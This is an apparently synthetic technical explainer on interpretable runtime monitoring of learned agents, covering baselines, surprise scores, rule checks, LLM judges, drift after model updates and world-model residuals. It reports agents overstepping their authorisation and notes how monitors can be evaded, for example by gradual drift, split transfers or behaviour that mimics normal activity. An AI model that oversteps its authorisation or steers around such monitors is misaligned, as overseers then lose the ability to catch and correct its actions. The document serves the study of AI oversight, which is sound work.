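# Interpretable runtime monitoring of learned AI agents: what counts as normal, when to raise an alarm, and what the alarm points to

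## Learned agents, their runs, and what a monitor sees

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it works and raising an alarm when its behaviour departs from a reference. For a pump or a web server, the reference usually comes from the design, such as a pressure limit or a maximum response time. A learned agent, such as a robot controller that learned by trial and error or a language model that operates software, has no comparable design for its behaviour. Its behaviour comes from training, and people find out what is normal mostly by observing it. Its monitor, a separate program that reads a record of the work as it happens, therefore needs a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour to compare each new piece of work against. Interpretable monitoring also requires that a person can tell from an alarm what set it off and can check whether the alarm was right.

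### Agents, runs and telemetry

An agent repeatedly observes, chooses an action and receives a result. The textbook case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For example, a program can learn to balance a pole hinged on top of a cart. At every tick it reads four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is tipping) and pushes the cart left or right along a track. Training adjusts the policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a loop in which the agent draws an action from the policy, applies it to the environment, and collects the reward and the new state. One action together with its result is a step. A run, or trajectory, is one complete episode, which here starts with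 the pole upright and ends when it falls or time runs out.

A language model with tools fits the same description, but the model itself only produces text. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) therefore treats such an agent as a language model plus a runtime, the ordinary software around it. The runtime packs the history and the tool descriptions into the model's input, then turns the model's output into a tool call or a final answer. The model and the runtime together determine the policy, so an operator who rewrites the prompt template changes the agent even if the model's weights stay the same.

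The running example is an invented agent that handles refund requests with four tools: L looks up an order, P reads the refund policy, R issues a refund, and E sends the customer an email, which ends the run. Its usual run is L, P, R, E, but it sometimes takes other routes, which can be just as good. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) stress in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that repeated runs of the same test can differ in their tool calls, reasoning and answers, and that several of the variants may be acceptable. A monitor therefore cannot judge a new run just by comparing it with one stored correct run.

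Telemetry is whatever the monitor can record of a run. For tool-using agents, Huo and colleagues include each step's reasoning, the proposed action, the action actually taken, and what the environment returned. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a common format for logging agent calls. Operators who host the model themselves can also log token probabilities and internal activations, which the survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In its simplest version, the method in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reduces each step to only 43 numbers: 32 that summarise the text, four for the model's uncertainty about its own words, and seven for such things as the tool, the delay, the output's length and any error.

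All of this is a record of messages about the world. The refund agent's monitor can read a line that confirms a payment, but it cannot see the customer's bank account. Dubey notes that if a tool returns a wrong amount in the right format, telemetry alone cannot reveal the error.

### Unusual, unsuccessful, harmful

In the statistical sense, an anomaly is an event to which the baseline gave a low probability. A failure is a run that did not do its task. A harm is damage to money, data or people, whether or not the task got done. The literature often merges these concepts. Wang and colleagues define an anomaly as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, which makes it a cause of failure by definition. An earlier version of their survey, *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), discusses a narrower rule from previous work, under which only a failed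 run can contain an anomalous step. *TrajAD* (2026) bases its definition on the rationality of the process rather than the outcome. None of these definitions matches the statistical one, which is the only one that a monitor that learns from normal runs measures.

The refund agent can produce each without the other two. Suppose it mistypes an order number, looks the order up again and then issues the refund. Two lookups in a row are rare, but the customer gets the money and nobody is harmed. In a second run, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and emails a polite acknowledgement without issuing the refund. This run is only a failure. It looks ordinary because the agent often sends an email straight after reading the policy, when a request does not qualify, and the customer writes again the next day. In a third run, the agent uses its usual sequence of tools and issues the right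 refund, but it violates another customer's privacy by including their home address in the confirmation.

Experiments also show that a monitor can raise alarms on healthy runs and miss failed ones. When Dubey ran agents at a setting that makes a model's choices more random, the monitor raised alarms on 36% of the healthy runs, even with a baseline from that same setting. In one batch of 30 such runs, 11 failed without any deliberate sabotage, and seven of those stopped without an answer. The behavioural monitor had no signal to detect in those seven runs, but a five-line check for an empty ending caught them all.

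An agent can complete its task and still do harm along the way. To test this, Wang and colleagues built 32 small workflows, ran each three times, and altered one decision in most of the runs, for instance by making the agent update the wrong order. Every update left a permanent audit record. When the agent could repair its work after failing a final check, the share of runs with a correct end state rose from 25% to 99%. The share without an unsafe operation stayed at 50%, because the agent could correct the order but had already changed one that belonged to someone else.

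Harm also varies in severity, and the user may have requested the harmful action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of sessions with the company's coding agent in which a model rated harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code) and separately rated how explicitly the user had requested the action.

### Baselines, written rules and judges

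Dubey fits a baseline monitor only on healthy (successful or acceptable) runs. Researchers call this a one-class monitor because it is trained without examples of failure. At each step, it predicts the next step's numbers and compares its prediction error with the usual error in healthy runs. It can flag faults that nobody anticipated. But it has no information about what the task requires, so two unusual runs can get the same score even if one is correct and the other disastrous.

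A rule check tests each run against requirements written by someone who knows the task. For refunds, the rules might be that an order gets at most one refund and that the agent must read the policy first. The check needs no healthy runs, and its alarm identifies the broken rule, but it covers only what the writer thought of. Dubey compared rule checks with the baseline monitor on the same runs. Checks that recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of the failures and raised no alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the baseline monitor caught 54% and raised alarms on 11 of the healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in that batch, which biases the comparison in their favor, but on 120 later runs they still caught 54% of the failures with no false alarms. Nobody has replicated the preprint's results, and many tasks have no total to recompute.

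The third approach is to give the transcript to a second language model and ask for a verdict. Such a judge needs neither a baseline nor a rule for every case, but each verdict requires a model call, and judges make mistakes. Dubey measured one judge, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, which caught 55% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. It found all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. The baseline monitor caught all of the corruption cases, which is a reason to run both.

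Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed system that combines written rules with a judge. The rules let harmless actions through, such as reading a file, and the judge reviews most other actions before they take effect. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot use that prose to persuade it to allow an action. Anthropic reports that in its own test with 1,053 paid testers, the judge blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

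### The surprise of a run

An event's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the baseline assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, so an event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/100 has a surprise of 6.64 bits. Suppose past healthy runs of the refund agent yield this table of which events follow which.

| After | L | P | R | E |
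|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Every run starts with L, so the first action carries no surprise. Now the agent produces the run L, P, R, R, R, E.

| Move | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| L to P | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| P to R | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| R to R | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| R to R | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| R to E | 0.95 | 0.07 |

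The probability of a run is the product of its step probabilities, so the run's surprise is the sum of the surprises at each step. This run totals 14.2 bits, nearly all from the two repeated refunds, compared with about 0.9 bits for the usual L, P, R, E. Given the probabilities in the table, roughly one run in 19,000 follows this sequence.

The table covers only what the agent did. A run also contains what came back. Write $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the response, and $h_t$ for everything before that action, including the opening request. The chain rule of probability then gives, for a run $\tau$ of $T$ steps that starts from a given request,

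$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;p(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The factor $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the action. The factor $p$ is the environment's probability for the response, once the agent has acted. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into two sums:

$$-\log_2 P(\tau)=\underbrace{\sum_{t}-\log_2\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{action surprise}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t}-\log_2 p(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{response surprise}}.$$

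*A space of goals* (2021) gives the same regrouping for agents that move between known states. The identity is exact, but a monitor estimates the probabilities in it from past runs, and those estimates may be wrong for the next run.

The split matters for the triple refund. Suppose the refund tool confirms 98% of calls and times out on 2%. If the first two calls timed out and the agent tried again, the refund responses carry 11.3 bits. If all three calls went through, the responses carry less than 0.1 bits, and the customer has been refunded three times. The action surprise is 14.2 bits in both cases, because the table is based only on the previous tool, not its result. A baseline that used the whole history $h_t$, as the formula requires, would probably find a retry after a timeout much less surprising. The split doesn't settle whether the agent or the tool is to blame, but a monitor that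 kept only the sum would lose evidence that bears on that question.

The agent's part is also easier to obtain than the environment's, because a reinforcement-learning policy gives its action probabilities directly, while the environment's probabilities are generally unknown. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can be trained without them. A monitor that measures how surprising the environment's responses are does need them, so it has to learn a model of the environment. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that robots have continuous states and actions, which makes the product a density rather than a probability. A density can exceed 1, which makes the surprise negative, and its value changes with the units of measurement. Dividing the prediction error by its usual size gives a measure that avoids both problems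 and is often used instead of surprise.

For a language model, an action is a string of tokens, or word fragments, so a long command accumulates surprise simply because it has more tokens. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore reports surprise per token. It holds the recorded history fixed and scores each action of a further-trained agent under the original model. Dividing by length makes commands comparable, but the resulting values no longer add up to the exact total. *TRACER* (2026) applies the same formula to the agent's turns and the user's. The split above instead counts a user's message as a response, since the agent does not choose it.

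Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested whether an agent's observations and actions carry different information. They used a retail agent that could call 16 tools or reply to the customer. They replayed its tasks up to an order lookup and replaced the result with a faulty one. Then they measured how surprising the faulty result was to the model and how it shifted the model's probabilities for the next action. This shift in the policy is related to action surprise but is not the same quantity.

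An outright error message affected both the surprise of the tool's result and the agent's most likely next action. A payment identifier that did not belong to the customer usually raised the result's surprise in context relative to its surprise under the tool's format alone (30 of 37 cases), but it never changed the most likely next action in the 16 cases where a change was possible. A false but valid order status had no consistent effect on the result's surprise, but it changed the most likely next action in 6 of the 20 cases where a change was possible. Over the rest of the run, 9 of 15 such changes led to a tool that modifies data. A monitor that checks only tool responses would therefore tend to miss the false status, which is the more dangerous of these two errors. The experiment covers one small model in one domain, and because the researchers forced the agent along a reference path,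 it measures which actions the agent was inclined to take rather than their outcomes.

### Measuring a monitor

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of bad runs on which it does. "Bad" can mean failed or harmful, and a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which.

Precision is the share of alarms that fall on bad runs, and it depends heavily on how common bad runs are. Dubey's baseline monitor detected 54% of bad runs and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy ones. At those rates, if half of 1,000 runs were bad, it would raise 270 correct alarms and about 87 false ones, a precision of 76%. If only 50 were bad, it would raise 27 correct alarms and about 166 false ones, a precision of 14%. An operator would soon stop reading alarms that were so often false.

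AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it needs no alarm threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dubey found values of 0.31 to 0.42 on the 11 unsabotaged failures, so the failed runs tended to look more normal than the healthy ones. A decent AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms. On 1,882 runs from another project, the monitor reached 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of the failures when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

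Published error rates also differ in what they count. Anthropic counts by action, reporting that its judge blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If wrongful blocks were independent, a harmless run of 100 actions would be wrongly blocked at least once about a third of the time. Anthropic's system lets the agent look for another way after a block, so a wrongful block usually leads only to a retry. A monitor that halted the run at every alarm would need a far lower false-alarm rate per action.

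## What "normal behaviour" can mean for an agent

Calculating any error rate requires deciding which runs are normal. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, which it expresses as the probability distribution of normal behaviour in a given task. This definition works for any concept of normality, so someone still has to choose one. For agents there are at least five candidates, and some runs are normal under one but anomalous under another.

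### Five senses of normal

A run is normal in the sense of *frequent* if runs like it are common, but frequent behaviour can still break the operator's rules. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that overstep their authorisation during tasks with several tool calls, using four runs of each task. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of the runs on average. A baseline fitted on all of those runs would assign higher surprise to a run that stayed within the agent's authorisation than to one that overstepped it.

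A *permitted* run breaks none of the operator's rules, but it may achieve nothing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give an example from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent looked up the customer's details and politely transferred the customer to a human, without making the reservation change the task required. It was allowed to use the transfer tool, and no tool returned an error. Some successful runs end with the same transfer, because some τ-bench tasks require no change.

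*Successful* runs reach the right end state, but some take a route that the operator forbids. Suppose the refund agent is required to read the policy before issuing a refund, but it looks up an order and refunds it without doing so. If the order happens to qualify, the customer gets the correct amount even though the agent broke the rule.

A run can also count as normal if it resembles the agent's own past runs. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for each agent because a coding agent and an agent that answers questions from documents have very different normal patterns. Running 300 commands an hour may be usual for a particular coding agent but extraordinary among a company's agents as a whole. *Hodoscope* (2026) instead compares groups of agents and highlights actions that are disproportionately common in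 one group, so that a person can inspect them. This can expose an agent that has misbehaved since its first day, which a comparison with its own past cannot.

Finally, a task may require a run unlike any before it. If a concert is cancelled and the organiser asks for refunds on 40 separate orders, the refund agent should issue 40 refunds. In the table of past runs, a refund follows a refund with probability 0.01, so if the agent issues them one after another, the 39 repeats add about 259 bits of surprise, even though the agent did what the organiser asked.

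A one-class monitor fitted on an agent's successful runs combines two of these senses. Its alarm means the run differs from what this agent usually did when it succeeded.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Statisticians also classify anomalies by how much of the record is needed to recognise them. A point anomaly, such as a $90,000 refund from a shoe shop, stands out by itself. A contextual anomaly is abnormal only because of its context. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of 35 °C in Germany, which is normal in summer but anomalous in winter. The refund agent normally issues refunds, but issuing one before looking up any order would be anomalous.

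*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) defines a collective anomaly as a set of observations that is abnormal even though each observation is normal in its context. For example, a bank customer's occasional $500 withdrawal is normal, but withdrawing $500 every day for a week is not. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent attempts five transfers to the same destination. Each is below the single-transfer limit, but together they total $24,000. One of the monitor's statistics compares the agent's mix of operations (balance checks, transfers and account management) with the mix in 100 earlier operations. After the fourth operation, the distance between the two is 0.00184 bits, far below the alarm threshold of 0.085. A separate rule, which adds up transfers to the same destination, blocks the fifth. The example is constructed,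 so it shows how a collective anomaly can escape a statistic but not how often that happens.

A monitor can also judge whether the combined behaviour of several agents is normal. If many agents each carried out one ordinary-looking part of an attack on another company's systems, each agent's record would show only its own part.

An anomaly's kind depends partly on what history the monitor keeps. If the monitor scores each tool call in isolation, the refund agent's three refunds in a row are a collective anomaly, because every call looks ordinary. If it conditions on the previous call, as the table of transitions does, the second refund is a contextual anomaly and raises the surprise at that step. The five transfers become a contextual anomaly only if the monitor keeps a running total for each destination. When agents cooperate across separate runs, the monitor has to combine their telemetry.

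### What a perfect probability model leaves open

Suppose an operator defines normal behaviour by its frequency and knows the exact distribution of healthy behaviour. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this is still not enough to determine which observations are anomalous. The problem arises with continuous quantities such as delays, because their density (the probability per unit of measurement near a value) depends on the scale used to record them.

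Take the time $x$, in seconds, that a tool needs to respond, and suppose that healthy delays have the density $p_X(x)=e^{-x}$, which gives an average of one second. Now suppose the monitor stores the logarithm $z=\ln x$ instead, a common choice for delays and one that Dubey makes. Nothing is lost, because anyone can recover $x$ from $z$. For an invertible and smooth change of scale $z=f(x)$, the change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

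$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The derivative $f'(x)$ measures how much the new scale stretches the neighbourhood of $x$. Where the scale stretches, the same probability spreads over a greater length, so the density falls. With several quantities, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume, replaces $|f'(x)|$. For the logarithm, $f'(x)=1/x$, so the new density is $x\,e^{-x}$.

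| Delay | Density per second | Density per unit of log-delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.905 | 0.090 |
| 2 seconds | 0.135 | 0.271 |

The two-second response is more anomalous than the fast one when measured in seconds but less anomalous on the logarithmic scale, even though both columns are exact and describe the same tool.

Other scales give other answers. If the monitor records $z=1-e^{-x}$, which is the share of healthy delays shorter than $x$, then $f'(x)=e^{-x}$ and the new density is 1 everywhere. No delay is then more anomalous than any other. Le Lan and Dinh go further and show how to produce any ranking at all. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, and define

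$$f(x)=\int_0^x\frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt.$$

Then $f'(x)=p_X(x)/s(x)$, and the formula returns a density of $s(x)$. Requiring the representation to have a known shape, such as a standard bell curve, does not prevent this in two or more dimensions, because there is always a continuous, invertible transformation that swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

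An agent's tool calls are discrete, so they have ordinary probabilities, which relabelling doesn't change. But the choice of categories can change which calls are more surprising. After the refund agent reads the policy, it issues a refund with probability 0.70 and sends an email with probability 0.25, so the email is more surprising. If the monitor instead records refunds in ten equally likely bands by amount, each band has probability 0.07, or 3.84 bits of surprise. The email still has 2 bits, so every possible refund is now more surprising than the email. Le Lan and Dinh note that dividing text into tokens raises the same problem for language models.

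Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that whether an event is anomalous should not depend on how it is recorded, which a reader could dispute. An engineer might reasonably answer that the logarithm is the right scale because a tenfold delay matters as much at 0.1 seconds as at 10. This answer relies on knowledge about the tool that the distribution does not contain, and Le Lan and Dinh ask only that people state such knowledge openly. One way to do so is to score each observation by the ratio of two densities, one for healthy behaviour and one for a background that represents what anomalies would look like. The factor $|f'(x)|$ appears in both and cancels, so the ratio is the same on every scale. However, someone has to guess in advance how the anomalies are distributed.

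Recording everything an agent does can also make anomalies harder to detect. In *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, Hoshen (2023) points out that rarity has a mathematical definition but being interesting does not. He gives the example of a detector that learns from pictures of ordinary birds and must then spot birds with very long beaks. It cannot succeed if its representation omits beak length, but if the representation includes hundreds of other attributes, their ordinary variation hides the difference in beaks. In a simplified model that Hoshen cites, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of attributes, so quadrupling the number of attributes halves the gap. The choice of what a monitor records therefore partly determines what will count as normal.

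### The argument from missing dynamics

In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of an agent's healthy behaviour, and what a monitor has learned about it may stop being true.

1. An alarm reports a deviation, so it needs a reference to deviate from.
2. A reference fitted on past runs is valid for future runs only if the future runs resemble the past ones.
3. An agent's behaviour shifts with the task, the prompt, the tools, the users and the model version.
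4. The reference therefore expires when these change, and the monitor may go on raising alarms, or staying silent, as if it had not.

This conclusion does not apply to a physical plant, because the same equations hold when its operating conditions change. An engineer who knows how a pump's flow depends on its speed and the pressure against it can calculate the expected flow at a speed the pump has never run at. Wear changes the constants in those equations, but usually slowly, and the engineer can measure them again. Nobody has a similar equation for calculating the refund agent's new transition table when its prompt changes.

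*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) attributes the variation between repeated runs to random sampling and to the infrastructure that serves the models. Randomness alone does not make a baseline out of date; the distribution of behaviour has to change. A die's rolls are random, for example, but a baseline for them stays valid because their distribution stays the same.

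The clearest evidence that an agent's normal behaviour can change comes from model updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers change a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers call. In its example, the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

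A model's behaviour may change under the same name, even if that name includes a release date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports repeating an experiment with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. The measured effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers an unannounced update, which could not be confirmed from inside the provider, and presents this as a single documented case.

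A reference can become slightly less accurate without becoming useless, so "expires" is too strong a word. Naagarajan and Streif fitted a reference on an airline agent that always chose its most probable next token, then switched the agent to random sampling and collected 150 new runs. A detector that reads the model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.818 before the switch. After it, the detector scored 0.793 with the old reference and 0.814 with one refitted on the new successful runs. The old reference was therefore only slightly worse, at least at ranking runs. How much a given change degrades the reference has to be measured.

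### Two measurements of a changed setting

Dubey tested how a monitor performs when the agent's underlying model changes. He calibrated the monitor on healthy runs of an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, then used it on an agent built on llama3.1:8b, a similar-sized model from a different company. The tasks, tools and fault-injection plan were the same. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance, and it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After he recalibrated it on healthy runs of the new agent, the AUROC was 0.885, so the new agent's failures were detectable and the old calibration had caused the poor result.

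Dubey also moved the monitor from the 7b model to a smaller one of the same family, and its performance again fell to chance. This result is harder to interpret because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller agent's failures may simply have been hard to detect. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 on another project's runs, which Dubey takes as a sign that its ranking can carry over to new agents even where its alarm threshold does not. The collapse to chance was reported in an unreplicated preprint, and other transfers may go better.

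The other measurement kept the agent the same and changed the customer, which is played by a language model in τ-bench. Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model that they ran themselves. The AUROC of a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547, even though it uses only the agent's side of the conversation. The AUROC of the detector based on internal activations went from 0.781 to 0.810.

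These two figures for the text detector are based on only 21 and 13 successful runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A larger set of 660 runs with the open model as the customer, 64 of them successful, gave 0.551, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But on the airline tasks alone, the text detector still scored 0.745 with the open model, based on nine successful runs. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the shop tasks, or from pooling the two kinds of task, rather than from an effect of the new customer on all tasks.

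Dubey's monitor failed with an old reference and recovered with a new one. The text detector was close to chance even with a new reference, which Naagarajan and Streif built from successful runs with the new customer. In that setting, the text of successful and failed runs no longer differed in a way the detector could use, so refitting could not help.

### Three replies

If behaviour depends on the task and the prompt, a monitor can condition on them by learning a separate baseline for each combination. This is the right treatment for a contextual anomaly, and it would stop the monitor from flagging a refund agent that retries after a timeout. But it needs a lot of data. Five types of request, three prompt versions, two sets of tools and two models make 60 combinations. Dubey requires at least 15 healthy runs for a baseline, so covering every combination would take at least 900 runs, and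 a new type of request would still have no baseline. Conditioning also works only for recorded context, so an operator cannot condition on a model update that the provider never announced.

**Refitting for each deployment** is one reply, and Dubey's recovery to 0.885 is the best evidence for it. He concludes that the healthy runs must come from the exact conditions of use, including the model's sampling temperature, tools and typical delays. *Recursive Governance* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure for new model versions: suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, build another from a fresh validation run, and reinstate the agent only if the validation succeeds. It allows no exceptions for its two highest-priority tiers of agent. The procedure is safe but slow, and it starts only when somebody knows that the model has changed.

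A monitor can avoid the wait by refitting continuously. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation because they raise fewer false alarms than fixed thresholds. However, such a baseline will also adapt to bad behaviour if the change is gradual enough. Refitting only on runs with a confirmed good outcome gives some protection, though the confirmation may be wrong. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of such errors by mixing failed runs into their reference set of 21 successful runs. When failures made up 30% of the mixture, the text detector's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation detector's barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849. They attribute the difference to the kind of failure. Most of the failed runs stopped too early, so most of their steps were ordinary, and the activation reference averages over steps. Failures with many abnormal steps could do more damage.

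*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert's view that a sufficiently capable agent could act in ways that resemble normal activity. This objection applies to every baseline of observed behaviour, refitted or not.

**Normal behaviour can be defined by rules instead of frequency.** A rule that an order gets at most one refund still applies after the provider updates the model. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that operators write such requirements down as contracts, for example that authentication code must pass security tests, and check every model update against them. Dubey's results support this approach. Checks that recompute an agent's stated total and confirm that it made every required call were carried over unchanged from qwen2.5 to llama3.1:8b. They caught all 110 failures and raised no alarms on the 10 healthy runs. Ten runs is a small sample,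 since a check with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would raise no alarms on ten healthy runs about once in 18 attempts. Still, the observed false-alarm rate was far below that of a monitor that raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs after a similar change of model. A security engineer described similar experience outside AI, telling Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag anomalous server and browser behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that human-curated signatures of known threats had worked better.

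Rules avoid the argument only if they come from the task. *TraceAegis* (2025) derives its rules from observed behaviour, generalising the paths an agent took through its tools into conditional constraints. The resulting reference tolerates more harmless variation but still depends on which runs were observed. The method also assumes that new data can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones. This is sensible while the set of tools stays fixed. If the operator later changes what a tool does, the old relationship remains in the reference until someone removes it. Rules written by people also need updating whenever the refund policy changes, although the operator made that change and so knows the rule is out of date.

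### The cold start

Conditioning and refitting both need past runs, which a new agent doesn't have. AWS lists anomaly detection without an established baseline as a common mistake, because it either raises too many false alarms or misses anomalies.

The number of reference runs a monitor needs depends on its task. A few may be enough to rank runs from most to least suspicious. When Naagarajan and Streif reduced their reference set from 21 successful runs to five, the activation detector's AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. With three runs, it was 0.803. On a set of arithmetic problems, where they had more successful runs, the gains from adding runs levelled off at about ten.

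Setting an alarm threshold with a low false-alarm rate takes many healthy runs. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a run scores higher than all $n$ previous healthy runs. If the next run is also healthy and comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to score highest, so it raises a false alarm with probability $1/(n+1)$. Five healthy runs give a false-alarm rate of about 17%, and 15 give about 6%. Reaching 1% takes 99, and the calculation no longer holds if the agent's behaviour shifts while the operator collects those runs.

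Healthy runs can also be hard to collect. On the airline tasks, an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in three of 50 runs, and 55 more runs added only three successes. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that it would take roughly a thousand runs to match the 64 successes they had for another agent, and those runs would repeat the same 50 tasks. Stronger agents succeed more often, but their successful runs may still be a poor sample. On a newer version of the benchmark, the successful runs were too few and unrepresentative, and the researchers gave up on fitting a reference there. An agent's first successes may well come on its easiest tasks, and a baseline fitted to those would make every hard task look abnormal.

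Until there are enough healthy runs to form a baseline, an operator can use written rules, which don't depend on past runs, or compare the agent with similar agents, as *Hodoscope* does with groups. Test runs before release can supply a first baseline, but in them the agent talks to testers and simulated customers instead of real ones. The text detector's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when the simulated customer changed, which is a reason to recheck such a baseline once real customers arrive.

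## Baselines that predict the environment: reinforcement-learning agents and robots

A monitor can model the environment, including a robot's own motors, joints and load, instead of the agent's policy. It learns what each action normally leads to and raises an alarm when the outcome is different. Retraining the policy can change the robot's behaviour, but it does not necessarily make this baseline out of date, because the same push on the same cart has the same effect whichever policy chose it. The baseline becomes unreliable if the new policy takes the robot into situations that were not covered in the model's training.

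### The residual

The monitor's designer records healthy runs and trains a model $f$ to predict the next state from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The residual is the observed next state minus the predicted one:

$$e_t=s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t).$$

Even a good model makes errors, so the designer then tests it on other healthy runs and records the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the residuals. The matrix describes how much each variable's residual varies and which residuals vary together. While the robot works, the monitor converts each new residual into a single number, the Mahalanobis distance,

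$$d_t=\sqrt{(e_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e_t-\mu)},$$

and flags the step if this distance is larger than nearly all the healthy ones.

With one variable, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the model predicts that the pole on the cart will be tipping at 0.20 radians per second after a push, and the sensor measures 0.35, a residual of 0.15. If healthy residuals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, this one is 7.5 standard deviations out and should almost certainly raise an alarm. If their standard deviation is 0.15, it is only one standard deviation out, which is an ordinary error. When the residuals follow a bell curve, the surprise of the new state (using natural logarithms) is half the squared distance plus a constant, so a monitor can use the distance in place of response surprise.

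A residual can be large even when nothing is wrong. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the model may be too small or the moment may be hard to predict. For example, prediction errors tend to rise when a robot makes contact with something. Their monitor therefore compares each score with scores from healthy runs at the same timestep.

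### World models as monitors

Some reinforcement-learning agents already come with a suitable model. DreamerV3, a widely used training algorithm, learns a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond, and lets the policy practise inside it. Developers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running instead. At every step it predicts the next 16 observations, and once those steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute errors:

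$$E_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|.$$

The policy and the world model learned from the same experience, so Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is also unreliable in situations the model predicts badly.

In one simulation, gravity increased by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees and kept falling, and the error rose with each fall. In another, the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow tripled while the arm was holding a ball in place, and the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, when the healthy arm was fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would therefore have raised a false alarm during the fetch. This is a good reason to compare each error with errors from healthy runs at the same stage of the task.

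The method also produced a clear signal on real hardware. The prediction error peaked when somebody hit a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew between the corners of a square. Errors were larger and noisier throughout the real flight than in simulation. The vertical speed never matched its prediction well, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. Domberg and Schildbach show individual runs but report no detection or false-alarm rates, so their results leave open how reliable an alarm based on this error would be.

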